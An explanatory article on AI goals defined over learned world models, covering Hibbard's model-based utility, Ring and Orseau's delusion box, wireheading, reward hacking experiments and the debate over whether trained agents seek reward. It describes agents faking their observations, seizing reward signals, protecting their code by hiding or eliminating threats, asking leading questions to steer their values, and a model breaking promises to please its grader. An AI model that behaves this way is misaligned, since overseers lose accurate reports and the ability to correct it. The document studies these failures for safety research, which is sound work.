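# AI objectives stated in terms of a learned model of the world

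## Agents that learn a model of their environment

An objective stated in terms of a learned model is a goal that an AI system evaluates using the model of the world it has built from experience, not only its sensor readings. The proposal goes back to Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). Hibbard observed that engineers can program a complete description of chess but not of the physical world. A capable machine working in the physical world will therefore have to learn its own description, and the people who write its goal will have to refer to a model that does not exist yet.

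For example, a household robot might have the job of keeping a flat clean. The bedroom is at the end of a corridor, behind a door that is usually shut. From almost anywhere in the flat, the robot cannot see whether the bedroom is clean, so it has to infer this from other information.

### Actions, observations and hidden states

Hibbard's framework, a common one in the field, divides time into steps. At each step *t* the agent sends an action *aₜ* to its environment and receives an observation *oₜ*. For the robot, an action might be rolling forward, opening a door or vacuuming the spot it is on, and an observation is a camera frame plus the bump sensor readings. The history *h* is the full list of actions and observations so far, (*a₁*, *o₁*, …, *aₜ*, *oₜ*). The robot's only information is this history and what its designers built in.

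Few designers would want to write a goal as a rule about histories, the lists of an agent's past actions and observations. Zheng (2023) gives two reasons in *Generalized Object Search*, a thesis on robots that look for things. The robot's success may depend on facts outside it, and the number of possible histories quickly becomes unmanageable. The usual remedy is to introduce a state, which consists of the facts about the surroundings that matter for the goal, whether or not the robot observes them. In Zheng's example, a robot has to clean a room, and the state includes whether any dirty spot remains, although the robot does not observe this directly.

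Since the state is hidden, the robot can at best hold a probability for each possible state given its history. Roboticists call this distribution the belief state, *b*. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the robot revises it by Bayes' rule:

*b*′(*s*′) = η · P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) · Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*)

The sum on the right uses a transition model of how states change to compute the probability of each new state from the old belief. The factor P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) comes from an observation model and gives more weight to states that would have made the new observation likely. The constant η makes the probabilities add up to one.

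For example, suppose the robot cleaned the bedroom three hours ago, a clean bedroom has a 10% chance of getting dirty each hour, and a dirty one stays dirty. The probability that the room is still clean is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The camera then detects muddy footprints in the corridor. If footprints appear there 60% of the time when the bedroom is dirty and 10% of the time when it is clean, the update lowers the probability of a clean bedroom to about 0.31, even though the robot has not looked into the bedroom.

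### Expected utility

To turn a belief into a decision, the robot needs a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose a clean bedroom is worth 1, a dirty one is worth 0, and a cleaning trip subtracts 0.3 for battery use and noise. Going to clean is then worth 0.7 whether or not the room is already clean. Staying put is worth the probability that the room is clean, which is 0.73 before the robot sees the footprints and 0.31 afterward. The robot therefore stays put until it sees the footprints, then goes to clean.

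A quick look round the door is better than both options, even with its penalty of 0.05, because the robot then cleans only when needed. Looking is worth about 0.87 before the footprints and 0.74 after. The designers did not have to add a reward for looking, because information is already valuable when the goal concerns the room and the robot is unsure about the room.

Planning further ahead repeats the same arithmetic. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as two equations that call on each other:

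*v*(*h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ · maxₐ *v*(*ha*)

*v*(*ha*) = Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) · *v*(*hao*)

Here *ha* is the history *h* followed by one more action, and *hao* adds the observation that follows. The first equation adds the utility of the present history to the value of the best next action, which is discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The second averages over the possible observations, weighted by the environment model ρ. Hibbard compares the result to a giant game of chess in which agent and environment take turns. The agent picks the action with the highest *v*(*ha*).

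This form of goal is quite general. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a utility function can express any preferences among gambles that meet four consistency conditions, and Hibbard points out that it can also encode a set of rules, by scoring each history according to how many rules the agent broke and how badly. But the equations don't specify how *u* turns a history into a number. The robot's designers could have *u* base its score on the last camera frame, or on the probability, estimated from the whole history, that the bedroom is clean.

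### Learning the model, and AIXI

The robot in the example already had the figures it needed, one in ten and 60%. A robot that learns has to find such figures for itself, and also has to learn that there are rooms, that rooms get dirty, and that footprints are related to dirt. The standard idealisation treats each candidate model as a computer program *q* that takes actions as input and outputs observations. Before it has observed anything, the agent assigns each program a prior probability ρ(*q*). The probability of a history is the sum of ρ(*q*) over all programs that would have produced the history's observations in response to its actions. The agent makes predictions by comparing these sums for the possible continuations.

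The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took this to its limit with an agent called AIXI. It considers every program for a fixed universal computer and gives a program of length |*q*| bits the prior weight 2^(−|*q*|), so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose two models fit everything the robot has seen. In one, the bedroom gets dirty when people are home. In the other, the same is true except on the second Tuesday of the month. If the exception takes ten more bits to write, the longer model starts with about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight. In Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI learns by dropping each program that no longer fits the history, and it chooses actions for the highest expected total reward over the programs left.

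No computer can run AIXI, because its search would have to determine which programs ever finish, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in general. AIXI serves as a theoretical upper limit, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still uses it that way. Hutter proved that no agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse than it in another. Hibbard comments in his book that many agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing something about Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI.

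### Where the designers write the goal

AIXI has a model of the world in a very full sense, but its goal is defined in terms of a reward signal rather than that model. Each observation has an ordinary part and a number called the reward, and the utility of a history is the latest reward. Reinforcement learning generally defines goals this way, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring in reward. AIXI uses its model to predict the reward.

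The cleaning robot, for example, would be scored by the reading of a dirt sensor. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes. Osei (2026) reported similar behavior by a trained system in a small experiment, described in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The experiment used a simulated floor of 25 cells, four of them dirty, on which a robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counted the cells that did not appear dirty. Osei wrote two fixed strategies by hand and ran them on 20 layouts. The one that only hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing to the bin. The one that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 deliveries. A neural network trained on the sensor's count,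 with a small navigation bonus, ended with a reading of 23 and no deliveries.

Osei deliberately built the gap into the environment and trained on a single layout, so the result does not show how common such behaviour is. The set-up is relevant to where a goal should sit because the network's input distinguished a clean cell from a rug over a dirty one, but the reward did not refer to that difference.

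Amodei and colleagues note that, in principle, any true objective has an equivalent reward defined over actions and observations, since the two together determine what the agent should believe about the hidden state. But such a reward tends to depend on the past in long and complicated ways, and they judge it prohibitively hard to use in practice. A designer who wants a clean bedroom would much rather define the goal in terms of the state of the bedroom.

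Stating an objective in terms of a model is easy if the designer also wrote the model. A chess program's internal board represents every piece, and checkmate is a property of that board, so the designer can state the goal in terms of it. A robot engineer can do the same by declaring a variable for each room, with the values "clean" and "dirty", and attaching utility to those values. The self-driving car that Google was testing when Hibbard wrote his book was a larger case. People compiled its maps, and engineers supervised how it learned to recognise cyclists and traffic lights and specified how it should respond to each. Its model covered only a small part of what its passengers knew. For example, it had no representation of the inside of a passenger's office building.

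Hibbard proposes a way to keep the goal about the bedroom when the designer has not written the model. He bases it on how people think. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, and because he could not hear them, he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. Their happiness was one of his motives, and he assessed it using a mental model he had inferred from past observations. A robot designed this way would score the bedroom's state in its learned model.

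### How much the designers know in advance

Whether designers can state a goal in terms of an agent's model of its environment depends on what they know about the environment beforehand. Hibbard distinguishes three cases. If they know the environment completely, as with chess, they can program the model in at the start and define utility on it. If they know nothing about it, they cannot define a utility function over the model, because the model could contain anything. The third case, in which Hibbard includes the physical world, covers environments they know something about but that are "too complex and dynamic to be pre-programmed".

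Hibbard argues that reinforcement learning also depends on what the designers know about the environment, even though the agent just follows the reward. Only a very special environment reliably tells an agent what it should do, so to assume that the reward signal does this is to claim significant knowledge. Defining the goal as a function of the observations has the same problem, because nobody could choose a good function without knowing what the observations mean. The designers' ignorance is therefore no reason to prefer rewards. Every way of stating a goal relies on some assumption about the world, including Hibbard's own method, as he acknowledges.

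He places the physical world in the middle because designers know a good deal about it but cannot write out a model detailed enough to act on. They know, for example, that it contains people, who have health and wealth, and businesses, which have buildings and debts. The book adds that a system modelling the relationships of billions of people would have a model that no human could design or even understand. This argument is more persuasive for agents with wide-ranging goals than for physical machines in general, since a thermostat also works in the physical world and its designers can write down the whole model it needs.

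Household robots are somewhere along this range. Roboticists still supply the part of the model that they can write, and the robot has to fill in the rest. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) reports tests of a one-armed mobile robot in a real home with a kitchen, a living room and a meeting room. The robot was given a map of the large furniture and appliances. It could detect any other object only when it was at the object's location and that location was open, so it could not perceive a cup in a shut cabinet. *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (2026) describes large homes where objects move about, the obstacles are unknown, and the planner does not know the full set of possible states.

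Much less of a large AI system in 2026 is built by hand. Genewein and colleagues describe the current method as training big neural networks to predict data, then adjusting them with some reinforcement learning. The prediction training minimises a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to what actually comes next. Engineers choose the data and the architecture, and training sets the internal quantities the network uses to predict.

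Stating a goal in terms of a learned model raises two questions. The first is whether the agent will keep its model accurate. If a robot gets credit whenever its model represents the bedroom as clean, feeding the model false evidence seems easier than cleaning. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized this option in 2011 with the delusion box, a device through which an agent can rewrite its observations before it receives them. The second question is how the designers can specify which part of the model they mean. A learned model of the flat might contain one quantity that tracks the dirt on the bedroom floor, another that tracks what a camera in the doorway would show, and another that tracks whether the owner complains. These quantities agree on most days, and the word "clean" could refer to any of them. With further learning, the model may also come to describe the flat in entirely different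 terms.

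## Agents that falsify their own observations

If a robot's score depends on what its camera shows, it can raise the score by altering the camera's image. This is an example of self-delusion, in which an agent deliberately alters its own observations so that it appears to have reached its goal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau added this option to the AIXI framework and worked out which agents would take it.

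### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment produces a true observation *oᵉ*, which passes through the box before it reaches the agent. What the agent receives is

*o* = *d*(*a*, *oᵉ*)

where *d* is a program that the agent itself supplies. Each action therefore has two parts, *a* = ⟨*d*, *aᵉ*⟩. The cleaning robot's *aᵉ* might be rolling forward, while its *d* replaces every camera frame with a stored picture of a tidy bedroom. At the start *d* leaves the observations as they are.

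The box represents anything that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that issues its reward. Ring and Orseau think a capable agent in the real world will probably find such a means of control, because it will have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings. The agent doesn't know about the box in advance, but they assume it has explored enough to be confident that the box exists.

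Ring and Orseau compare four agents that all plan with the equations of the previous section and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. They present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems and proofs.

### Four agents and what they do with the box

Like AIXI, the **reward-seeking agent** takes its latest reward, here a number between 0 and 1, as its utility. It adds up rewards over a fixed number of future steps.

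Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Programming the box to output a constant reward of 1 is worth at least *P*, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Honest work is worth at most *P*·*r* + (1 − *P*), which assumes that it would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent must prefer the box once

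*P* > *P*·*r* + (1 − *P*), or equivalently *P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The threshold is 0.5 for an agent that earns nothing by acting honestly and 0.91 for one that earns 0.9 that way.

These figures are upper limits, because both assumptions favour honest work. If honest work yields a reward of 0.6 whether or not there is a box, the agent switches at *P* = 0.6. If the agent loses nothing from a failed attempt, any chance of success is enough to make it switch. Exploration can push *P* as close to 1 as the agent likes, so *P* will eventually pass the threshold for every *r* below 1.

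*AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a simple case in which an agent moves around a grid. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads as about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the programming language handles safely. This is far more than it could earn without altering them. The demonstration illustrates the argument but does not test it, because the agent is programmed to maximise the number it receives.

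The **goal-seeking agent** has no reward signal. Its utility is 1 at the moment it reaches its goal, as determined by a function of its observations, and 0 otherwise. Each step of delay halves the value, so a goal *n* steps away is worth 2⁻ⁿ.

Suppose the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal has length *m*, and producing them honestly takes *l* actions. Faking them is worth at least *P*·2⁻ᵐ and the honest route is worth 2⁻ˡ, so the agent uses the box once

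*P* > 2^(*m* − *l*)

If one frame of a clean floor satisfies the robot's goal, and the robot needs 12 steps to drive to the bedroom and vacuum it, the threshold is 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.05%. The threshold is this low largely because the discount is steep. If each step of delay reduced the value by only 1%, the robot would need to be about 90% sure of the box. Whatever the discount, cheating has to be a shortcut, because the agent gains nothing by it when *m* equals *l*.

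**The prediction-seeking agent** gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half, by weight, of the environments it still considered possible, so it makes roughly −log₂ ρ(*q*) errors before learning an environment with prior probability ρ(*q*). If the flat in all its detail has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the robot might make about a thousand errors before learning it. "There is a delusion box here" is a much less specific hypothesis that fits many environments, so the agent can learn it with fewer errors. It can then set the box to show a blank frame forever and predict every later observation correctly.

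The **knowledge-seeking agent** has utility −ρ(*h*), the negative of its history's prior probability, so it does well by ruling out as many candidate environments as possible. It learns nothing from a blank frame that it programmed itself, since every environment with a box would have shown the same frame. If it looks behind the bedroom door, it can rule out every environment in which the room is in a different condition from the one it sees. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will avoid the box because using it keeps the agent from learning about the inner environment.

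This last result is weaker than the others. Ring and Orseau formally claim only that an idealised agent, which already knows the true environment when it chooses its actions, "will not consistently use" the box. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but such a robot would have no reason to clean the bedroom once it knew how dirty the room was. Hibbard argues more generally that knowledge-seekers have a very specialised utility function, while designers need a remedy that works for many different goals.

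### Why a self-deluding agent might still act on the world

An agent that has set its reward to 1 may still do harm, even though it has nothing left to gain. In Ring and Orseau's second model, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. The agent keeps its perfect reward only while its code keeps running the delusion box, so it has to protect that code.

They consider a simplified case in which the agent either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton" that sets the box to output zero. The optimal reward-seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. It can also keep watching for threats, because it needs to falsify only the reward, not its other observations.

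The other two box-users have to overwrite the observations themselves, which blinds them to their environment. A goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could get by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might also decide that reaching the goal without the box is easier. The strict equivalence with a survival agent holds only in the simplified case, and only for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same of learning agents in the long run.

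### Dewey's argument and his alternative

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, reached a similar conclusion at the same conference without using a box. He argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, a goal people don't have. Designers reward the agent for doing what they want, but a sufficiently capable agent will look for ways to get the reward without doing what they want, including changing its environment. The cleaning robot might hold down the button its owner uses to signal approval. It would not need to falsify its observations, because the approval signal really would arrive.

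Dewey proposed building agents that are uncertain about their own utility function. Their designers specify a set of candidate functions *U* and a rule for what counts as evidence for each one. As *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on the proposal, describes it, the agent considers each possible future history and scores it with the mixture of utility functions that it would believe in if that history came about:

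value of *a* = Σₕ P(*h* | *a*) · Σ_U P(*U* | *h*) · *U*(*h*)

Any reward becomes evidence about *U*. If the robot presses the approval button itself, the press is poor evidence that the owner approves, so a good rule would give the robot nothing for it.

An agent with a bad rule for interpreting evidence has a motive to steer what it learns. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its owner wants the bedroom cleaned or left alone. It cleans imperfectly, so it would score 0.6 if the owner wants the room cleaned and 1 if the owner wants it left alone. A neutral question is equally likely to get either answer, so the expected score is 0.8. A leading question gets "leave it alone" nine times out of ten. If the robot's rule is to take every answer at face value, the leading question raises the expected score to 0.96, so the robot asks it. A rule that accounted for the wording would remove this advantage,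 and the robot would then prefer the neutral question because the answer is more informative.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents that learn their values have this problem, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Dewey's proposal therefore depends heavily on the evidence rule. So does a value learner with access to a delusion box, because its history records that it programmed the box, but only a rule that uses this record will discount the faked evidence.

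### Wireheading, reward hacking and error

The word "wireheading" goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Rats could press a bar to send current through a wire into a reward centre of their brains and, as Hibbard recounts, neglected eating to do so. In AI, the term means obtaining the reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to wireheading for reinforcement learners, because in both cases the agent's own action raises its reward. He regards the box as the natural extension of wireheading to agents without a reward signal, such as the goal-seeker.

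Self-delusion and wireheading overlap without being the same. The robot that holds down the approval button is wireheading with accurate observations, and the goal-seeker that fakes a picture of a clean floor is deluding itself with no reward signal to seize. Researchers also draw the line around wireheading differently:

- *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts Ring and Orseau's function *d* so that it acts on the reward alone. A sensor that the agent has changed to report 1 every time is an example.
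- *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the word to tampering with the program that computes the reward, or with its output. If the agent influences how that program is trained or updated, the paper calls it feedback tampering.
- *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to any manipulation of the measurement process.

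Reward hacking is a broader category than wireheading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as the case where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The trained network in Osei's experiment, which hid dirt under a rug, fits this definition. It changed the floor and left the sensor alone, so it did not falsify its own observations. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking that needs a different remedy. A better reward function would help when an agent hides dirt, but not when it controls the sensor reading.

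An agent that makes an honest error has not tried to alter the evidence. Hibbard's example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. A robot makes the same kind of error if it reports that a bedroom is clean because a towel has fallen over its camera.

The agents in Ring and Orseau's model don't need to believe anything false, whereas people who deceive themselves usually come to believe something because they want it to be true. A reward-seeker can know that the bedroom is filthy and that its reward of 1 comes from the box. Its utility function refers to the reward it receives, and it does receive 1. "Delusion" describes the situation from the point of view of the designers, who wanted a clean bedroom.

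### Four test cases

Someone who watches a film chooses to receive observations that don't match their surroundings. Hibbard points out that films update his model of make-believe worlds but not his model of the real one. A film about happy dogs wouldn't convince him that his own dogs were happy, so watching it is not self-delusion. A robot whose goal was scored on its last camera frame, however, could satisfy that goal by watching a film of a clean bedroom.

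Taking a drug for pleasure is closer to wireheading than to falsifying one's observations. Ring and Orseau compare their reward-seeker to a drug user but note that the agent can still reason and receive information. They find the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker more like human users, since both blind themselves to the world. Hibbard says he avoids methamphetamine because he foresees that he would stop valuing his health and his wife. That is a reason not to change one's goals, but the delusion box does not change an agent's goals.

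A robot deludes itself if it covers its camera because its reward goes up when it sees no mess, but not if it is keeping dust off the lens while it vacuums. The first case is also reward hacking. It is wireheading by the 2025 paper's definition but not by the 2019 paper's, because the program that computes the reward is working as written.

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person floats in a tank while the machine stimulates their brain to give them experiences they chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel. Once inside, they don't know they are in the tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter the tank, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They also want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person. Critics reply that people may refuse because they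 are attached to the life they already have.

Someone who wants to write a novel and enters Nozick's experience machine is self-deluded in the full sense, because they forget having entered and falsely believe they are writing one. Someone who wants only pleasant experiences gets exactly what they want from the machine. A reward-seeking agent is like this second person, so Nozick's argument gives it no reason to refuse to enter.

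### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker maximises reward by definition. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that reinforcement learning need not produce agents like that. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters θ directly, the reward *R* enters only through the update after an action:

θ ← θ + α · *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *h*)

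Here π(*a* | *h*) is the probability the network assigned to the action it took, and α is the step size. A positive reward makes that action more likely in similar situations. The formula does not require the network to represent reward, let alone pursue it.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button when a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation produced the behaviour, which is probably something like recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no established motive to press it. It even has a reason not to, because rewarding itself for pressing the button would make it put away less rubbish in future.

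Training favours whatever earns the most reward, but Turner argues that it selects for reward-seeking no more strongly than for anything else that reliably accompanies reward, such as tidying up. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it as such. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the reward-maximising policy, but they assume exhaustive exploration that a real agent would not survive. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward signal but denies that real training approaches AIXI in the limit.

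One reply is that the objection covers only part of reinforcement learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to a forum, attributes to the writer Gwern the view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's argument is about methods that adjust a policy directly, while other systems search through predicted futures for the highest-scoring plan. A network trained by a simple method could also learn to search this way internally. Turner suspects that what matters is how much of an agent's computation goes into search while it is running.

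Another reply is that a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner had assumed that an agent would form its goals before it had any concept of reward. He has since accepted part of this reply and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is a natural outcome because it is one simple goal that fits every training task, but calls it far from certain. Training could equally favour related goals, such as being deployed.

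An agent that seeks reward and one that seeks to do the task act alike whenever doing the task earns the reward, so behaviour during training can't distinguish them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader. They trained copies of a model on synthetic documents that made different claims about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' choices. In one scenario, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete its task. A late, capabilities-focused checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time after training on those in which it rewards honesty. The tendency to side with the grader generally increased during reinforcement learning.

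This suggests that the model had not learned only to finish tasks, since it usually left the task unfinished when it believed that honesty would score better. However, the documents may have worked partly as hints about what the model ought to do. Pleasing a grader is also different from rewriting the reward, because an agent could care a great deal about the grader's verdict without wanting to fake it.

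The 2011 argument therefore still applies to agents that predict the consequences of their actions and score them by the reward or observations they will receive. These include AIXI and any planner with a reward predictor as its goal, provided the planner's model includes some way to tamper with the input. The argument applies to a trained network to the extent that training has made it pursue the signal itself. It does not apply to a robot that has simply learned to go after dirt or, if Hibbard is right, to one that scores the state of the bedroom in its learned model.

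## Utility computed from the learned model

Hibbard proposes to score the robot on the state of the bedroom in its learned model. A stored picture of a tidy bedroom would raise the robot's score only if it made the robot more confident that the bedroom is clean, and a robot that knows it is looking at a stored picture has no reason to be. His 2012 paper gives the equations for such a utility function and works through two small examples in which an agent could deceive itself but does better by observing its environment.

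### From a history to a number

The agent starts by finding the model that best explains its history:

λ(*h*) = the program *q* with the highest P(*h* | *q*) · ρ(*q*)

Here P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce the observations in *h* in response to the actions in *h*, and ρ(*q*) is *q*'s prior probability, which depends on its length, as in AIXI. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable program, which may contain chance events, while AIXI keeps every program that fits its history.

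Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that listed the observations would give them a probability of 1, but each further observation would add a bit to the list and halve the program's prior. The probability the first program gives the observations falls more slowly on average, so over a long history the first program has the higher product of prior and probability.

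For real agents, Hibbard has in mind models such as dynamic Bayesian networks. Such a network is a list of variables, each with a rule that gives its next value, or the probabilities of its possible next values, from the current state.

The agent then searches the model for the structure that its designers described, which they might have specified with text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. In one of Hibbard's examples the utility is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", so the agent has to find John Smith in its model, and then his health. Hibbard assumes that the utility function's code includes a method for this matching but does not discuss how it would work.

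Last, the agent averages the utility over the hidden states that its history leaves open:

*u*(*h*) = Σ_z P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

Each *z* is one possible history of the model's hidden states. Its probability comes from Bayes' rule, as the robot's belief state does. If the goal concerns only whether the bedroom is clean now, the sum has two terms. After the muddy footprints, the robot gave a clean bedroom a probability of 0.31, so the utility of its situation is 0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0, or 0.31. The agent uses this *u*(*h*) in the usual planning equations.

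### The training period

An agent without a model cannot evaluate this function, so Hibbard first gives it a training utility function that motivates it to learn about its environment. At some time step *M*, it switches to its mature, model-based function. In his book, Hibbard suggests that the training function could be the one Ring and Orseau gave their knowledge-seeking agent. The designers might choose *M* from experience with similar environments, or the agent might set it by checking how well its model predicts. In many real settings the agent would need to keep learning after the switch, and for these he suggests mixing the two functions or alternating between them.

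During training, the agent can also experiment with the delusion box. This matters later because an agent can avoid the box for the right reason only if its model includes what the box does.

### Why actions have to count

The utility functions of Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker and goal-seeker depend only on observations. Hibbard's utility function depends on the whole history, including the agent's actions, and he regards this difference as critical.

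Suppose that a working camera at the bedroom door shows a tidy room 95% of the time when the room is clean and 2% of the time when it is dirty. A robot that starts with a 0.31 probability that the room is clean should raise it to about 0.96 after receiving a tidy picture. If the robot has just told the delusion box to play a tidy picture, however, that picture was certain to appear whether the room was clean or dirty, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 0.31. A utility function that ignored the robot's actions would use 0.96 in both cases because the picture is the same.

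Hibbard therefore sees no conflict between his result and Ring and Orseau's. He argues that if the utility function could not depend on actions, the agent could not account for its own inability to see as it compared possible futures.

### An agent that has to match a hidden variable

His first example is a game with three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is true if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was true, except that 1% of the time the result is flipped.

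The agent has two sensors, *o* and *p*, which normally show *s* and *v*. It also has a delusion box, a switch *b* that disconnects both sensors and lets the agent set them to any values. The agent's only other action, *a*, is a guess. The designers, who do not know the model in advance, specify a utility of 1 when the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" on either sensor, and 0 otherwise.

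To apply this specification, the agent first has to discover that a third variable exists. Without noise, the game repeats a cycle of seven steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* (shown on *o*) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *r* (on no sensor) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *v* (shown on *p*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sensors read 1 and 0 at both step 1 and step 4, but different readings follow, so something other than the current readings must record the place in the cycle. The agent can also switch the box on for a few steps and off again, and the cycle usually resumes as if nothing had happened, so that record must be outside the sensors. Hibbard argues that the shortest model that explains all this has three environment variables with the rules above. He wrote a program that tried 1,458 candidate sets of rules of the same length,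 and the only two that fitted were the same rule written in a different order.

If the 1% reversals happened to coincide with a particular action during training, the agent could still wrongly infer that the action caused them. Hibbard claims only that the agent is very likely to find the right model after long enough training.

Once the agent has the model, the specification matches *r*, and the agent's best guess is the more probable value of *r*. The expected utility of a step is then the larger of P(*r* is true) and P(*r* is false), so the agent gains by becoming more certain of *r*'s value. According to Proposition 3 of the paper, the agent will not switch on the box.

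The rules determine exactly how much the agent's success rate falls when it blinds itself. In his book Hibbard gives the honest agent a success rate of 0.99, but his equations imply that it can succeed every time, because *r* is a copy of the value that *o* showed one step earlier. If the agent blinds itself for one step, it has to infer that value from older readings and will be right 99% of the time. After ten blind steps its next guess is right about 94% of the time, and after a hundred about 66%. The rate approaches 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Every blind step makes the agent's guesses less accurate and the box adds no utility to make up for it, so the agent strictly prefers to look.

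### An agent that has to predict what it will see

In the other example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent can observe. The sensor *o* shows the variable *s*, unless the agent uses the box to write its own value to *o*. Two other variables act as a counter, and *s* takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent scores 1 when its guess at one step equals *s* at the next step.

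An agent that watches *s* can predict it correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½, or 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of *s* and scores 0.5. Hibbard's figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent sees the current *s* before guessing the next one. If each action comes before that step's observation, as in his general framework, the agent that watches *s* averages 0.75, which is still well above 0.5.

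This example supports a weaker conclusion than the game with the hidden variable. It shows that the agent shouldn't leave the box on permanently, but using it between draws doesn't lower its average. Since *s* cannot change for four steps after a draw, the agent only needs to observe it once, at the right moment. It could spend the other three steps watching pictures it made itself and still average 0.875.

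The example also shows that the agent's behavior depends on which variable it matches to the specification. The specification refers to "the environment variable that is observed", which Hibbard intends to mean *s*. If the agent matched it to the sensor reading *o* instead, it could write its own guess on the sensor and score 1 at every step. He argues that training lets the agent distinguish the two, because *o* returns to the value of *s* whenever the agent switches the box off. An agent that had never tried the box would have seen no difference between them, and the shortest model would use one variable for both.

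### The general argument

Hibbard takes the examples to illustrate a general reason why agents of this kind will not delude themselves. It has three premises:

- The agent's utility depends on hidden states of the environment, not on its observations as such.
- More accurate estimates of those states allow the agent to make better choices.
- The delusion box makes the estimates less accurate.

If all three hold, the agent loses by using the box. Each depends on a condition that the examples satisfy but other cases may not.

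### State-based goals that favour the box

The delusion box is part of the world, so a complete model of the world will include it. A goal that refers to the state of the environment can therefore still reward self-delusion. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter analysed this possibility in an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*.

They split each state *s* into an inner state *š*, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion function *d* that describes what the agent has done to its incoming signal. A utility function is "inner state based" if it gives the same number whatever *d* is. For such a function, the value of an action *a* is

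*V*(*a*) = Σ_š P(*š* | *a*) · *u*(*š*)

The delusion function no longer appears in the expression, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The proof takes only three lines because the result follows almost directly from the definition.

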